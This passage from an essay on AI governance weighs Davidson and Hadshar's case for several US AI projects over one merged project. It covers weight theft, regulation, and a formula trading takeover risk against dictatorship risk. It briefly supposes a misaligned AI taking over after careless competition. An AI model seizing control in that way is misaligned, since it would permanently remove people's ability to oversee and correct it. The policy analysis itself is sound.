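Security against theft could change how the two scenarios compare. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend, more money to spend on security and probably more government protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it might have more staff and buildings for spies to target. Davidson and Hadshar think merging would be more likely to stop smaller groups from stealing model weights than to stop China, which would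 have the resources and a stronger motive to keep trying. They admit that they aren't security experts and that a single project might be the only option that is secure enough.

The most serious weakness in their argument is that they seem to expect more of government when there are several projects than when there is one. They think it "pretty feasible" for government to regulate a race between several projects, but doubt that it could design limits that would hold if there were only one. They accept that both scenarios depend heavily on the American government doing a good job and that regulation might fail, but their best guess still relies on the more optimistic view of regulation.

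That view has become harder to defend since they wrote, because the Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises instead of legislation. A fair comparison might therefore be between several poorly regulated projects and one poorly controlled project. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that a government can still improve bad regulation later, whereas a sole project might become too powerful to correct. That reply is good if the main danger is a human dictatorship, but much weaker if careless competition leads to an AI takeover first, because a takeover would also be permanent.

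The choice then depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is. Let $t$ be the chance of an AI takeover with several projects, $f$ the fraction of that risk a merger would remove, $d$ the extra chance of permanent dictatorship it would create, and $w$ how bad a dictatorship would be compared with a takeover. If these are the only two considerations, merging is better when

$$ft > wd .$$

Suppose a merger removes a fifth of the takeover risk ($f = 0.2$) and adds five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, merging is better only when the takeover risk is above 25%. If a dictatorship is half as bad, the threshold is 12.5%. If merging worsens the race with China enough to make takeover more likely, $f$ is negative and no level of takeover risk justifies merging.

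Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say they haven't modelled the trade-off. With these numbers, their estimate supports keeping the projects separate. Someone who put the risk at 40% could agree with everything else they say and favour a merger.

They think that how well a single project or several projects are set up matters more than the number of projects, and they would rather improve both arrangements than push for a merger. They suggest, for example, keeping several projects but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable AI. The companies would still check each other's power, but the American government would have to decide whether to let the body slow them down when Chinese companies might not slow down.
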